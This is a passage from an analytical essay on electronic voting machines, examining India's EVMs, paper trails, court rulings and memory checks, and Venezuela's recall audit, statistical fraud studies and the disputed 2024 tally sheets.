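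The same two companies are involved at nearly every step. Their engineers do the first checks, and faulty machines go back to them for repair or replacement, according to The Pioneer's *As EC prepares for assembly polls, UP, Goa initiate first level checks* (2026).

### Captured booths and vanishing voters

Indian officials wanted machines partly to stop booth capturing, in which a gang seizes a polling station and votes for everyone. The machines accept at most four votes a minute, so a gang would need more than four hours to cast 1,000 votes, and an officer can end the voting at any time by pressing a key. Khanna wrote that the machines had effectively eliminated booth capturing.

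Debnath, Kapoor and Ravi (2017) tested this in *The Impact of Electronic Voting Machines on Electoral Frauds, Democracy, and Development*. Like Fujiwara in Brazil, they used the staggered rollout, in which machines reached state elections in different years. They compared the change in places that had just switched with the change over the same period in places still using paper, so that they would not mistake a national trend for an effect of the machines. Turnout fell after the switch. They interpreted the fall as the disappearance of fraudulent votes, since it was concentrated in states where rigging had often forced officials to repeat polls. Winning margins also shrank.

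Desai and Lee, in *Technology and Protest* (2021), applied a similar comparison to the gradual introduction of the machines and found only ambiguous evidence that turnout fell. Their clearest result was a large drop in invalid votes, with a matching rise in votes for minor candidates. Voters can't spoil a ballot on the machines, so some who used to do so in protest seem to have chosen an obscure candidate instead.

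The drop in invalid votes is the firmer finding because officials count invalid votes directly, whereas ballot stuffing has to be inferred from a fall in turnout. Unfamiliar machines might also have kept real voters away, though that would not easily explain why turnout fell mainly in states known for rigging.

These results fit poorly with an argument both judges made in 2024. Khanna cited studies showing that the machines had increased participation, and his colleague Dipankar Datta took rising turnout as a sign of public confidence. If the machines stopped gangs from casting fake votes, turnout should have fallen at first, and a later rise could have many causes.

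### Taking a machine apart

In 2010, an anonymous source gave a real Indian voting machine to a team that included Hari Prasad, an engineer from Hyderabad; J. Alex Halderman, who later investigated the Antrim County error; and Rop Gonggrijp, a Dutch activist who had campaigned against voting computers in the Netherlands. Wolchok, Halderman and colleagues (2010) published the results as *Security Analysis of India's Electronic Voting Machines*.

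The team demonstrated two attacks. One replaced the part that displays the totals with a lookalike that showed false ones. The other used a small device, attached to the memory chips, that could change the stored votes between polling and counting and reveal the order in which people had voted. Both attacks required opening the machine, but neither touched the program, so burning the software permanently into a chip gave no protection against them. The researchers added that this design also stopped officials from reading the program back out to check it. They recommended a voting system that people could verify without trusting the machine.

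The ECI replied that its machines were tamper-proof as it used them, with seals, guarded storerooms and party agents watching. These safeguards made the attacks harder, but they did not rule out tampering by an insider with access to the storeroom. In a close seat, a little tampering in a few places might be enough to change the result.

In August 2010, police arrested Prasad at his home over the alleged theft of the machine and pressed him to name the source. A court released him on bail about a week later. Indian engineers learned from the arrest that finding a flaw could hurt them more than it would hurt the ECI. Brazil's electoral court, by contrast, invited Aranha's team in, though with restrictions.

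The study's findings apply to an older generation of machine. The M3 model, which India introduced after 2013, encrypts the traffic between its units and permanently disables itself if someone tries to reach its chip or memory. These features should make both attacks much harder, but that assessment relies on the ECI's description of them, because the commission has not given outside researchers an M3 to take apart.

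### The printer arrives

The ECI met the political parties within weeks of Prasad's arrest, and in October 2010 they agreed to add a paper trail. Subramanian Swamy, later a leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), had petitioned the courts for one after the 2009 general election. According to the journalist Utkarsh Anand, the Delhi High Court had dismissed the case, and Swamy took it to the Supreme Court.

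By the time Swamy won, in October 2013, the government had already changed the election rules, and the ECI had tried printers in a by-election in Nagaland. The Supreme Court called a paper trail an "indispensable requirement of free and fair elections" and ordered the government to pay for the printers. It also praised the ECI's efforts and let it introduce the printers in stages, without a deadline. The ECI did not reach full coverage in a general election until 2019, six years after the ruling and 15 years after it had put voting machines in every polling station. The courts' main contribution was to make the paper trail a legal requirement that the ECI could delay but not drop, which never happened with Brazil's printers.

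At first, officials counted the slips from one randomly chosen polling station in each assembly segment, the area that elects one member of a state legislature. In 2019, N. Chandrababu Naidu, a regional party leader, and others asked the Supreme Court to raise this to half of all machines, and the court raised it to five stations per segment. The court thought more checks would give parties and voters "greater satisfaction", though it did not doubt the system's accuracy. It chose five largely because the same staff could count that many slips without delaying the results much. It did not decide whether five stations were statistically enough.

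Under Indian law, the paper slips override the machine count, which matters as much as how many slips are counted. If the two disagree, the returning officer, who runs the election in a constituency, must correct the result to match the slips. Officials can therefore correct a wrong result without holding a new election, a requirement of Rivest and Wack's stronger standard that many paper trails fail to meet. A candidate may ask for the slips from particular stations to be counted, but the returning officer may refuse a request that seems frivolous or unreasonable. Returning officers have allowed such counts in 100 cases since 2017, and the slips matched the machine count every time.

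The printer also opened a new way into the machine. The control unit doesn't need candidates' names, but the printer needs the name and symbol to print for each button. Engineers create an image for each candidate on a laptop 10 to 15 days before the vote, then copy the images to the printers with a device called a symbol-loading unit. The ECI told the court that this process cannot change the printer's program. Still, it is the only stage at which data about the candidates enters the system.

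### The 2024 judgment

The Association for Democratic Reforms (ADR), a non-profit that had won earlier election reforms in court, filed a new petition in March 2023. ADR and the other petitioners argued that the machines could be rigged, not that anyone had rigged them, and that voters had a right to know that officials had counted their votes correctly. They asked the court for a return to paper ballots, slips that voters could handle and put in the ballot box themselves, or a count of every slip. Justices Khanna and Datta rejected all three requests on 26 April 2024, while voting in the general election was under way.

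Khanna's main reason was that officials had found only one discrepancy in past checks. They had compared the slips with the electronic count for 41,629 randomly chosen machines and had matched more than 40 million slips. The discrepancy occurred at a polling station in Andhra Pradesh in 2019, where the presiding officer had failed to delete the votes from the morning test. Khanna accepted that voters had a fundamental right to an accurate count, but held that a full count of the slips was only one of several ways the state could protect that right.

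He also gave practical reasons. The slips are soft, sticky thermal paper, and officials sort them by candidate into bundles of 25, a process that takes about five hours. Counting more would delay results and require twice the staff. People make mistakes when they count by hand, and some cheat. He expected "misuse, malpractices and disputes" if voters could handle the slips.

The record is strong evidence against a fault or fraud affecting machines across the country, because the stations were chosen at random and the one error found in more than 40,000 checks had an innocent explanation. It is much weaker evidence about any single close seat. The practical objections to a full count are real but not decisive. The ECI planned about 1.05 million polling stations for 2024, or roughly 250 per segment, so a full count would involve about 50 times as many slips as the present sample. That is a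 lot of work, but India counted most of its votes by hand as recently as 1999, and sticky paper is a fault of the printer the ECI chose. As a middle course, the court could have had the ECI count more slips only where the margin was small, but the petitioners had not asked for that.

Khanna invited the ECI to study counting the slips by machine, perhaps with barcodes for the party symbols. This would save time, but barcodes would make the slips somewhat weaker evidence because voters can't read them. A faulty printer could print the right name above the wrong code, and the voter wouldn't notice.

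Voters' own checks of the paper slip are also a weak safeguard. If the slip shows the wrong candidate, the voter may complain in writing, and the presiding officer supervises a test vote. Only 26 people had complained, and officials rejected every complaint. Khanna treated the number as reassuring, but a voter whose complaint fails risks prosecution for making a false declaration, and a test vote would not reproduce an occasional fault. Many voters may not look at the slip in the seven seconds they have, as Jamroga and colleagues found elsewhere.

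Datta agreed with the result but wrote that he had "serious doubt" about ADR's good faith, and complained that people challenge the machines whenever an election is near. But ADR's lawyers had first raised the case before a bench led by Khanna in July 2023, and Supreme Court Observer's *VVPATs for Voter Verification* records that the bench declined to hear it urgently. The hearing on the merits came nine months later, three days before voting began, so the ECI could argue that it was too late to change the procedure. Philippine judges also faced the difficulty of late challenges, though in India the court itself had contributed to the delay.

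The judges added two safeguards. Officials must now seal the symbol-loading units and keep them with the voting machines for at least 45 days after the results, the period in which a loser can challenge the election. Candidates who finish second or third may also choose 5% of the machines in each segment and ask, within seven days, for a check of their permanent memory. Engineers from BEL and ECIL do the check, and the candidate pays for it, with a refund if the engineers find tampering.

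Letting losing candidates choose which machines to check was a good idea, because they know which results look odd. The two companies were a worse choice of inspectors, because they wrote the program, built the machines, tested them before the vote and helped to load the symbols, and now they certify that nobody has tampered with them. Candidates pay these companies to look for faults that the companies themselves could have caused.

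### Checks at the loser's expense

The first requests followed the 2024 general election. JURIST's *India election commission receives 11 applications to verify memory of election machines* lists eight from parliamentary candidates and three from state races. The BJP, which had just won the election, made three, as did the opposition Congress party. Each candidate had to deposit 40,000 rupees per machine. Checking 5% of the machines in an average-sized segment, about 13, would require a deposit of about 500,000 rupees, and a parliamentary seat usually contains seven or eight segments.

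The ECI and ADR then disagreed over what the engineers were supposed to check. Under the ECI's procedure, they mostly ran a new test election on the machine and compared its result with the slips. ADR objected that this showed only that the machine could count on the day of the test. Karan Singh Dalal, a losing candidate in Haryana, had filed a separate case. The Supreme Court of India's *Office Report of Fresh Case* (2025) describes a third petition, by Sarv Mitter, which asked for a policy on checking the original memory of all four components, including the symbol-loading unit.

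Khanna, by then chief justice, sided with the petitioners on the main point. In February 2025, he told the ECI not to erase or reload the machines' data during a check, explained that the court had wanted an engineer to certify the memory itself, and called the fee too high. In May, the court accepted a revised procedure, which the ECI issued on 17 June 2025. Under it, the engineers examine the memory and run a test election only if the candidate wants one. The commission took more than a year to produce a procedure that did what the judgment required, and the manufacturers' engineers still carried out the checks.

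| Election | Requests | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General and state elections, mid-2024 | 11 | Procedure disputed in court until 2025 |
| Maharashtra, November 2024 | Checks for 10 candidates | All machines passed |
| Bihar and eight by-elections, November 2025 | None | No checks |
| Five state and territorial elections, 2026 | 4, all in Tamil Nadu | No result reported by late June 2026 |

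The Maharashtra checks covered 31 control units, 31 printers and 48 ballot units, and eight of the ten applicants attended, according to OrissaPOST. The ECI said the exercise proved "yet again, that the EVMs [electronic voting machines] are tamper proof", the Deccan Herald reported. Checking 31 machines cannot prove that, but the losing candidates had picked out machines they suspected, and the engineers found nothing wrong with any of them.

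After the 2026 state elections, a BJP spokesman, Shehzad Poonawalla, said that the opposition blamed the machines on television but did not ask for checks (The Pioneer, *Opposition uses EVMs ECI to justify electoral defeats BJP*, 2026). He has a point, because a party that believes somebody rigged hundreds of machines has a strong reason to pay for a few checks, even expensive ones. But a party that distrusts the manufacturers has little reason to pay for their certificate, so the small number of requests does not show that the opposition secretly trusts the machines.

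### The demand for paper returns

Most of the recent dispute is about the voter rolls, but it now includes the machines. In 2025, Rahul Gandhi of Congress began accusing the ECI of "vote theft", mainly through faulty rolls. On 30 September 2026, the opposition alliance, known as INDIA, made six demands. Four concerned the rolls and voter registration, one concerned the ECI's accountability, and one was for a return to paper ballots, according to The Sentinel's *Ballot voting instead of EVMs, pre-SIR rolls for future polls* (2026). Nine days later, the alliance's leaders told India's president that the BJP had "completely manipulated" both machines and rolls in several elections, according to Mid-Day's *Election Commission row* (2026).

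The slip counts do not support the claim about the machines. In Bihar in November 2025, officials counted the slips from 1,215 randomly chosen stations and found no discrepancy, the ECI reported. Paper ballots would also not fix a wrong voter roll, because if officials strike a genuine voter off the list, that person cannot vote by any method. The minister Shobha Karandlaje replied for the BJP that the party would win with either system, according to Webindia123's *Whether ballot papers or EVMs, BJP will win* (2026). Her reply doesn't address whether anyone can check the machines. The parties' positions have also changed with their election results. BJP politicians were among the loudest critics of the machines after losing in 2009.

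Priyank Kharge, home minister of Karnataka state and a Congress politician, has made a more useful proposal. In December 2024 and again in September 2025, he asked the ECI for a technical audit under court supervision and a contest for independent experts to attack the machines. In October 2026, he offered to have Karnataka pay for it. The ECI points to a challenge it held in 2017, when it invited political parties to tamper with machines under its own rules. Two expressed interest but neither took part, according to Webindia123's *EVM security cannot be settled in Keshav Kunj* (2026). Kharge answered that parties don't have the skills. Brazil's experience supports him, since its public tests exposed serious faults only because the electoral court let computer scientists in. India has no comparable tests, so its government can defend the machines only by citing their design and the slip counts.

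Officials read out each machine's results separately, so parties can see how a village or neighbourhood voted and may punish it. In 2026, the Supreme Court asked the government to consider totalisers, devices that add up several machines and show only the combined result (Roy, *Supreme Court asks Centre to examine introduction of totalisers*). The ECI agreed that totalisers could hide local voting patterns but raised practical and legal obstacles. Totalisers would also make results harder to verify, because polling station figures let parties check the published results against their own records and let officials check a box of slips against the machine that printed them. If India adopts totalisers, it will need a way to keep the station figures available for audits while hiding them from local politicians.

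## Venezuela: from the 2004 recall vote to the missing results of 2024

Venezuela's touch-screen machines have printed a slip for every vote since their first use in August 2004, so the country started with the paper trail that India took years to add and Brazil never got. But officials counted few of the slips in 2004, and statisticians were still arguing about the result seven years later. In 2024, the election authority, the CNE, named a winner without publishing figures from any polling station. The opposition put the machines' tally sheets online, and they showed that its candidate had won easily.

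### Six months to a recall vote

Venezuela's 1999 constitution allows a recall vote on a president after half the term if 20% of voters sign a petition. Opponents of Hugo Chávez, who was elected president in 1998, spent much of 2003 and early 2004 collecting signatures, and the National Electoral Council (CNE) decided which ones counted. The Supreme Court had appointed a new CNE in August 2003 after the legislature failed to agree on one. The constitution did not provide for this procedure, as Delfino and Salas note in *Analysis of the 2004 Venezuela Referendum* (2011). The new council rejected one petition as premature. It supervised a second in November 2003, then required many signers to confirm their signatures in May 2004.

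In February 2004, in the middle of this fight, the CNE chose a consortium of Smartmatic, the software firm Bizta and the telephone company CANTV to supply new voting machines. Smartmatic was about four years old and had never run an election. That May, the press reported that a state investment fund owned 28% of Bizta, which then bought the shares back. The stake gave the opposition one more reason to distrust a purchase by an authority it already considered partisan, though it doesn't show that anyone rigged the machines.

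The opposition had asked for a hand count. The referendum had one question with two possible answers, so counting by hand would have been much easier than in a Philippine election with dozens of contests. Felten, Rubin and Stubblefield (2004), in *Analysis of Voting Data from the Recent Venezuela Referendum*, attributed part of the opposition's suspicion to the use of electronic machines for such a simple vote.

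Each voter touched "yes" to remove Chávez or "no" to keep him, checked the printed slip and put it in a box. Each polling station had one box for up to three machines, so slips from different machines could get mixed together. After voting closed, each machine connected to the CNE's server over a telephone line before printing its tally sheet. *In Search of the Black Swan*, by the economists Hausmann and Rigobon (2012), reports that the opposition had understood that the sheet would be printed first and that data would travel only from the machine to the server. A sheet printed after a two-way connection cannot prove that the server had not changed the totals, so only the slips could provide that proof.

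The CNE announced that 59% had voted to keep Chávez and 41% to remove him. Machines had recorded about 87% of the votes. Exit polls by two opposition groups had shown about 62% for removal. The Organization of American States (OAS) and the Carter Center, which both observed the vote, accepted the official result.

### The audit that mostly did not happen

The CNE refused to open all the boxes. It promised instead to count the slips for 192 machines, 1% of the total, on election night. On the day of the vote, it announced that it would draw the sample from only 20 urban counties, leaving out more than 300 others.

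Hausmann and Rigobon report that officials counted 78 of the 192 boxes, and that the opposition attended only 28 of those counts. The Carter Center's observers watched six audits. In one, the count matched the tally sheet exactly. In the other five, the CNE's auditor would not let anyone open the box, saying the instructions did not include counting the yes and no slips. The CNE had issued the audit rules three days before the vote, and many auditors, poll workers and soldiers did not know what they were supposed to do. The Carter Center wrote that the CNE had "squandered a crucial opportunity" to build trust.

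Delfino and Salas suspected fraud, not just poor planning. In the 26 centres where they found that the audit took place in front of opposition witnesses and international observers, the number of people who had signed the recall petition averaged 54% of the votes cast, compared with 37% across all 192 selected centres. They calculated that chance would produce such a gap once in 50 million draws. But the 26 centres were not a random draw, because opposition witnesses were more likely to turn up, and to insist on a count, where the opposition was strong. The gap is good evidence that the election-night audit was useless as a sample, but it does not show that anyone cancelled the other counts to hide fraud.

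### One hundred and fifty stations

The CNE held a second audit at the observers' request. On 18 August, three days after the vote, it drew a sample of 150 stations. Over the next two days, officials counted the slips from those stations with observers from the Carter Center and the OAS present. The count matched the machines' results to within 0.1%.

The opposition refused to take part. It had wanted all the boxes brought to one place before the draw, so that nobody could alter the selected ones afterwards. The CNE left the boxes in military custody around the country and opened them 24 hours after the draw. It also rejected the Carter Center's program for choosing the stations and used its own, on its own computer. A pro-government member of the CNE supplied the program's seed, the number it starts from. State television broadcast the draw live but did not show which stations the program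 chose.

The observers inspected each box for broken seals, cracks and holes, but nobody asked the witnesses who had signed the seals on election night to confirm their signatures. The opposition's complaints were reasonable, and the CNE could easily have met them. Drawing numbered balls in public, as COMELEC later planned to do in the Philippines, would have removed the need for a program or a seed. But by staying away, the opposition gave up its best chance to inspect the seals and the slips.

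### Was the sample random?

Within three weeks of the vote, Hausmann and Rigobon had a theory of how fraud could have escaped detection in this audit. Súmate, the group that had organised the petition drive, had asked them to study the results and supplied the data. Under their theory, somebody could have altered the results in 3,000 of the 4,580 centres with machines and left the other 1,580 alone. If the program that selected the audit sample could choose only from those 1,580, every box the auditors opened would match its machine.

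They looked for signs of this in the relationship between signatures and votes. In the unaudited centres, 10% more signatures went with about 9.6% more yes votes, compared with about 10.6% more in the audited centres. The economists then drew 1,000 random samples from the unaudited centres, and fewer than 1% showed a difference this large. They concluded that the audited centres were not a random sample.

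Their summary, that signatures in the audited centres were associated with 10% more votes, makes the gap sound larger than it was. The regression showed that votes rose more steeply with signatures in those centres, not that the centres had 10% more votes. Votes also rose less steeply there with the number of registered voters, which works in the opposite direction.

The Carter Center tested the theory by examining the program. The CNE gave observers the source code, the finished program, the list of stations and the sample. The Center's experts confirmed that the code produced the finished program and that the same seed always gave the same sample. They then ran the program 1,020 times, and each of the 8,141 stations on the list came up at least 14 times. The list omitted only six stations that had machines. The Center concluded that the sample came from all the automated stations and not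 from a pre-selected group.

This ruled out a program that could select only stations that had not been tampered with, but it left open another possibility, which Hausmann and Rigobon also raised. The same seed always produces the same sample, so anyone who knew the seed before the referendum could have listed the 150 stations in advance and left only those untouched, and the program would still have passed all of the Carter Center's tests.

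*Black Swans, Conspiracy Theories, and the Quixotic Search*, by Weisbrot, Rosnick and Tucker, also addresses this version of the fraud claim. If the audited centres were clean and resembled the rest of the country, their results should show how Venezuelans really voted. In those centres, 41.6% voted to remove Chávez, almost the same as the official 42.2% for all centres with machines. If the recall had passed with 50.1%, the chance of drawing a sample with so few yes votes would have been about one in 1.4 million.

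The theory holds only if voters at the untouched centres were unusually supportive of the government. Weisbrot and colleagues checked this against the 2000 presidential election, in which Chávez won 61.8% in the audited centres and 61.4% nationwide. The audited sample therefore looks ordinary, and the fraud that Hausmann and Rigobon described could not have changed the winner.

Somebody could still have replaced the slips in the chosen boxes during the 24 hours between the draw and the count. That would have required the right paper, matching codes and cooperation from soldiers in many places. Hausmann and Rigobon themselves thought a conspiracy to change hundreds of boxes would probably leak. The audit is strong evidence that Chávez won, though it would have been stronger if the CNE had secured the boxes before the draw.

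### What statistics could find without the slips

Other researchers looked for fraud in the published figures. One popular theory held that the machines had a cap on yes votes and recorded any further ones as no. This would leave several machines in the same centre with identical yes totals, and no machine with more. Felten and colleagues simulated the referendum 1,238 times, randomly assigning the voters in each centre to its machines. The pattern appeared in an average of 163 centres in the simulations and 190 in the real data. Chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Hausmann and Rigobon also rejected the cap theory.

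Felten and colleagues warned that such tests would miss a smarter method of cheating. If every machine switched 10% of yes votes to no, the figures would look natural, and only a count of the paper slips would reveal the change.

Hausmann and Rigobon's other test looked for fraud that was worse in some centres than in others. Let $\chi_i$ be the number of people in centre $i$ who meant to vote yes, and $\phi_i$ the change that fraud made to the count, so the recorded votes are $v_i=\chi_i+\phi_i$. The exit polls $e_i$ and the signatures $s_i$ both measure $\chi_i$ imperfectly:

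$$e_i=\alpha\chi_i+\varepsilon_i \qquad s_i=\beta\chi_i+\eta_i$$

The economists predicted the votes from each measure, using the other to correct for noise. The parts of the vote left unexplained are then

$$\zeta_{1,i}=\phi_i-\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\alpha} \qquad \zeta_{2,i}=\phi_i-\frac{\eta_i}{\beta}$$

If the errors $\varepsilon_i$ and $\eta_i$ are uncorrelated with each other and with the fraud $\phi_i$, the two residuals can be correlated only through $\phi_i$, and their covariance equals the variance of the fraud. In the 342 centres with exit polls, the correlation was 0.17, too large to attribute to chance. The economists took this as a sign of fraud.

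The conclusion depends on the errors in the signatures and the exit polls being unrelated. Opposition activists had collected both. Where Chávez's opponents were outspoken, they might have been more willing both to sign in public and to talk to an opposition pollster, while his supporters avoided the pollster. Both measures would then overstate the yes vote in the same places without any fraud. Weisbrot and colleagues also pointed to an exit poll that the economists had not used, in which the American firm Evans/McDonough interviewed 53,045 voters and found 55% for keeping Chávez.

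Delfino and Salas found it suspicious that yes votes followed signatures so closely in centres with machines. The correlation between the two was 0.989 in those centres, compared with 0.607 in centres that counted by hand. They expected yes votes to vary widely where few people had signed, perhaps out of fear or because the nearest signing point was too far away. They suggested that somebody had forced the machine results to follow the signatures.

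Jiménez (2011), in *Forensic Analysis of the Venezuelan Recall Referendum*, showed that the pattern needed no such explanation. He generated artificial signatures from the official votes, assuming only that the signers were a random subset of the yes voters, and got nearly the same pattern. The hand-counted centres were much smaller and often remote, so their results varied more. Delfino and Salas had anticipated part of this objection by comparing only hamlets, where the machine results also followed the signatures more closely than the hand-counted results did. This is their best evidence, but the hamlets that got machines may also have been better connected, with a signing point nearby.

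### Shuffling the voters

Jiménez had his own reasons to doubt the official result. He trusted neither exit polls nor signatures and used only the official figures. The last two digits of a voter's identity number determined which machine in the centre they used, which was as good as random. The votes at each machine should therefore look like a hand dealt from a well-shuffled pack. For machine $i$ in centre $c$, he measured the departure from this as

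$$Z_i=\frac{Y_i-E_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad E_i=p_c\tau_i,\qquad \sigma_i^2=E_i\,(1-p_c)\left(1-\frac{\tau_i-1}{\nu_c-1}\right)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the number of yes votes at the machine, $\tau_i$ is the number of voters assigned to it, $\nu_c$ is the number assigned to the whole centre, and $p_c$ is the share of the centre's assigned voters who voted yes. $E_i$ is the number of yes votes expected at the machine under random assignment, and $\sigma_i$ is the typical gap between the actual and expected numbers. Across 18,297 machines, the sum of the squared scores was 13 standard deviations higher than random assignment predicts.

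That could have innocent causes, so he checked whether the odd machines favoured one side. He picked the 706 machines with the most abnormal numbers of people not casting a valid vote, and they leaned towards Chávez much more than a random set would. The 1998 presidential election also had many abnormal polling units, but they did not lean either way. He estimated that without the bias Chávez's share would have been between 47% and 57%, compared with the official 59%. He concluded that a reversed result was plausible but not proven.

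The example with the lowest score in his data suggests a duller explanation. These are the figures for the three machines in centre 7990:

| Machine | Voters assigned | Yes | No | Total valid votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 607 | 174 | 272 | 446 |
| Second | 600 | 81 | 70 | 151 |
| Third | 610 | 235 | 375 | 610 |

The third machine recorded exactly as many votes as it had assigned voters, while the second recorded only a quarter as many. Most likely, the second machine broke down and poll workers sent its voters to the third. An early breakdown would also fit the second machine's unusually high share of yes votes, since Jiménez himself notes that the government campaigned hard to bring out its supporters in the afternoon and evening.

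If breakdowns like this were more common in the poor districts that supported Chávez, the abnormal machines would tend to favour him even without fraud. Jiménez rejected this explanation because the 1998 data showed no such pattern. But the touch-screen machines were new in 2004, so the 1998 data is weak evidence of where they would fail. Matching the centres across elections would have allowed a more direct test, though he had no way to match their codes automatically.

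The papers by Jiménez and by Delfino and Salas appeared with several others in a 2011 issue of *Statistical Science*. In her introduction to them, *Election Forensics and the 2004 Venezuelan Presidential Recall Referendum*, Carriquiry (2011) judged that none of the studies could by itself prove deliberate fraud, but that together they made a persuasive case. She also called Hausmann and Rigobon's conclusion "somewhat of a stretch". The studies support one another less than they would if they were independent, because several rely on the same signatures and exit polls, and a flaw in either would affect all of those studies.

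The count at 150 stations deserves more weight than any of these tests because it compared the machines' results with slips that voters had been able to read. The statistical studies could only look for patterns that fraud might have left. Jiménez agreed that a full audit is the best way to settle such a dispute. The CNE could have done one using the slips in the boxes, but it chose not to count them all.

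### A leak in the secret ballot

The next crisis, in November 2005, was about ballot secrecy. Shortly before parliamentary elections, an opposition technician showed during a test of the machines that he could recover the votes in the order they were cast. The CNE was also using fingerprint scanners to stop people voting twice, and these recorded the order in which voters arrived. Matching the two lists could reveal each person's vote, as in the attack that Aranha's team demonstrated in Brazil in 2012.

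Venezuelans had good reason to worry about this. By law, a newspaper had to publish the identity numbers of everyone who signed the recall petition, and Jiménez describes the intimidation and persecution of signers before the referendum. The CNE agreed to remove the fingerprint scanners, which largely solved the secrecy problem, but the main opposition parties withdrew days before the vote anyway. Jiménez links the withdrawal to the parties' claims that there could be fraud again, as they believed there had been in 2004. Only about a quarter of voters took part, Chávez's allies won every seat, and the parties that withdrew had no seats in the legislature for five years.

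The CNE had already begun to count more paper slips. In the October 2004 election for state governors, officials hand-counted the slips for one randomly chosen machine in every centre. From 2006, they opened the boxes for about half the machines on election night. When Nicolás Maduro won the 2013 presidential election by about 1.5 points, the CNE extended the count to the remaining boxes and reported almost no differences. The loser, Henrique Capriles, also wanted a check of the signed voter registers, because counting slips cannot show whether somebody voted in another person's name.

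The machines also recorded defeats for the government. Chávez narrowly lost a constitutional referendum in 2007, and the opposition won control of the legislature in 2015. A government able to change the machines' totals at will would probably not have let either result stand.

### The supplier disowns a result

In July 2017, Maduro's government held an election for a constituent assembly with power to rewrite the constitution. The opposition boycotted it, so turnout was the main measure of its legitimacy. The CNE announced that more than eight million people had voted. On 2 August, Smartmatic's chief executive, Antonio Mugica, told reporters in London that the real figure and the announced one differed by "at least 1 million votes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voter turnout in Venezuela election was inflated by 1 million, says CEO* (2017). He did not directly accuse Maduro's government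 of changing the figure.

*Voting machines and election systems* (2017) noted that the error could have gone in either direction, but other evidence suggests that the CNE had inflated the number. Internal CNE data seen by Reuters showed that only 3.7 million people had voted by 5.30 p.m., according to the Gulf Times' *Venezuelan poll turnout figures manipulated by 1mn votes* (2017). The CNE's president, Tibisay Lucena, called Mugica's statement irresponsible and raised the possibility of legal action. According to DW, the council argued that Smartmatic's estimate had no basis in the data, which only the council held.

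Mugica had not given the CNE his evidence when he spoke. Smartmatic also wanted to protect its reputation with other governments, including the Philippines. But its account is more credible than the CNE's, because it was accusing a customer of 13 years and the accusation ended the relationship. The CNE could have answered by publishing turnout at each polling station, but it never released detailed results for that election.

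Mugica also said that the manipulation would not have happened if auditors from all the parties had been present, according to Reuters' *Venezuelan election turnout figures manipulated by 1 million votes* (2017). Because of the boycott, the opposition had no agents at the polling stations to collect copies of the tally sheets, as they normally would have, so only the supplier could contradict the authority.

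In March 2018, Smartmatic (2018) announced that it had closed its Venezuelan offices and could not vouch for the regional and municipal elections held in late 2017 without its involvement. The *Miami Herald* later reported that one of the company's software managers had travelled to Caracas before the elections of October 2017 and May 2018 to provide certificates needed to run its programs, although Smartmatic had said in 2020 that it had supplied no machines, licences or services to the CNE since the 2017 dispute. If the *Herald*'s sources are right, the CNE still needed its old supplier after breaking with it.

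### A supplier closer to the authority

The CNE had chosen Ex-Clé as a replacement within weeks, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The Replacement Killers* (2017). The company was known for its fingerprint scanners, which it had supplied to the Venezuelan state for years. The U.S. Treasury Department sanctioned it in 2020, and the department's *Treasury Continues Pressure on Maduro Regime for Role in Fraudulent Elections* alleged that an alternate member of the CNE, who was also in the military, managed the company's procurement from inside the council. The U.S. government was trying to force Maduro out and had reason to present the company in the worst light. But if the allegation is true, the CNE had replaced a supplier able to contradict it with a company that one of its own officials helped to run.

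In 2020, a warehouse fire destroyed almost all the Smartmatic machines. The CNE and Ex-Clé designed a replacement and first used it in 2021. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) judged the new system robust. Parties could inspect it in a series of audits before the election. The parties the Center met, including the opposition, trusted it to count correctly and keep votes secret.

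The closing procedure has also changed since 2004, and the machine now prints its tally sheet before it connects to the CNE. Poll workers and party agents sign with a finger on the touch screen, and their signatures appear on the sheet. The machine prints the sheet on security paper, with a hash of the machine's vote record at the top and a digital signature at the bottom. A square barcode holds the results, so anyone with a smartphone can copy them without typing errors. Party agents receive their own copies, some of them printed after transmission.

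Officials then draw at least half of the machines at random, usually by pulling papers from a hat, and count their slips by hand in public. In 2024, the rules required a count for 55.4% of machines. An altered program would probably have produced visible mismatches in thousands of rooms, and a changed total at the CNE would not have matched the sheets.

The final stage was much less open. Party agents at the CNE's headquarters could watch the progress of transmission, but only three officials could see the incoming votes. Publishing the results by polling station required a separate decision. The CNE had withheld them in 2017 and again after a 2023 referendum on Essequibo, a territory that Guyana governs and Venezuela claims.

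### Two results for one election

The opposition entered the July 2024 election at a disadvantage. The government barred the winner of its primary, María Corina Machado, from standing, and the CNE failed to register her replacement. Edmundo González, the third choice, got on the ballot. A new rule required party agents to be registered voters at the polling station they watched, which made it hard for the opposition to place agents in government strongholds. The CNE also opened 1,762 new voting centres, at least 175 of them in offices that distribute social benefits.

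Shortly after midnight on election night, the CNE declared Maduro the winner, saying it had counted 80% of the votes. It claimed, without giving evidence, that a cyberattack had prevented it from publishing results by polling station. Meanwhile, opposition supporters were collecting the tally sheets and putting them online.

| | CNE's announcement | Tally sheets published by the opposition |
|---|---|---|
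| Coverage | 80% of the votes | 81.7% of polling stations |
| Nicolás Maduro | 51.2% | 30.4% |
| Edmundo González | 44.2% | 67.1% |
| Turnout | 59% | 60% |
| Results by polling station | None | Yes |

The missing sheets could not have changed the winner. Even if every voter at the missing stations had chosen Maduro, González would still have won by about 55% to 43%, assuming those stations had an average number of voters. Opposition agents probably found it hardest to get sheets from government strongholds, so the real margin may have been smaller than in the table.

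The government said the sheets were forgeries. The Carter Center examined the data and several paper originals, found the required security features, and concluded that the sheets were genuine and showed a "clear and convincing" victory for González. Other outside auditors and academics also judged them legitimate. Because the Center had only 17 experts and observers in the country and watched just seven polling stations close, its confidence in the national result came mainly from the sheets.

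The CNE had simple ways to prove a forgery. It had received a paper copy of the tally sheet from every polling station, which a cyberattack could not have altered, and it could have published these next to the opposition's. Officials could also have held a public recount of the slips, which the army was holding. The CNE did neither, and it cancelled three post-election audits, including one that could have tested its claim of an attack. At Maduro's request, the Supreme Court reviewed the material and confirmed his victory, but no opposition or independent observers attended, and the court published no evidence.

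The opposition suspected the machines in 2004, but the best evidence supported the official result. The machines appear to have counted correctly in 2024, and their printed tally sheets exposed a result that the CNE would not document. The sheets were useful as evidence because thousands of people had taken copies home before anyone announced a winner, and the hash, signature and barcode made the copies hard to dismiss as fakes. A paper trail held only by the CNE would not have helped, since the paper slips stayed in army storerooms.

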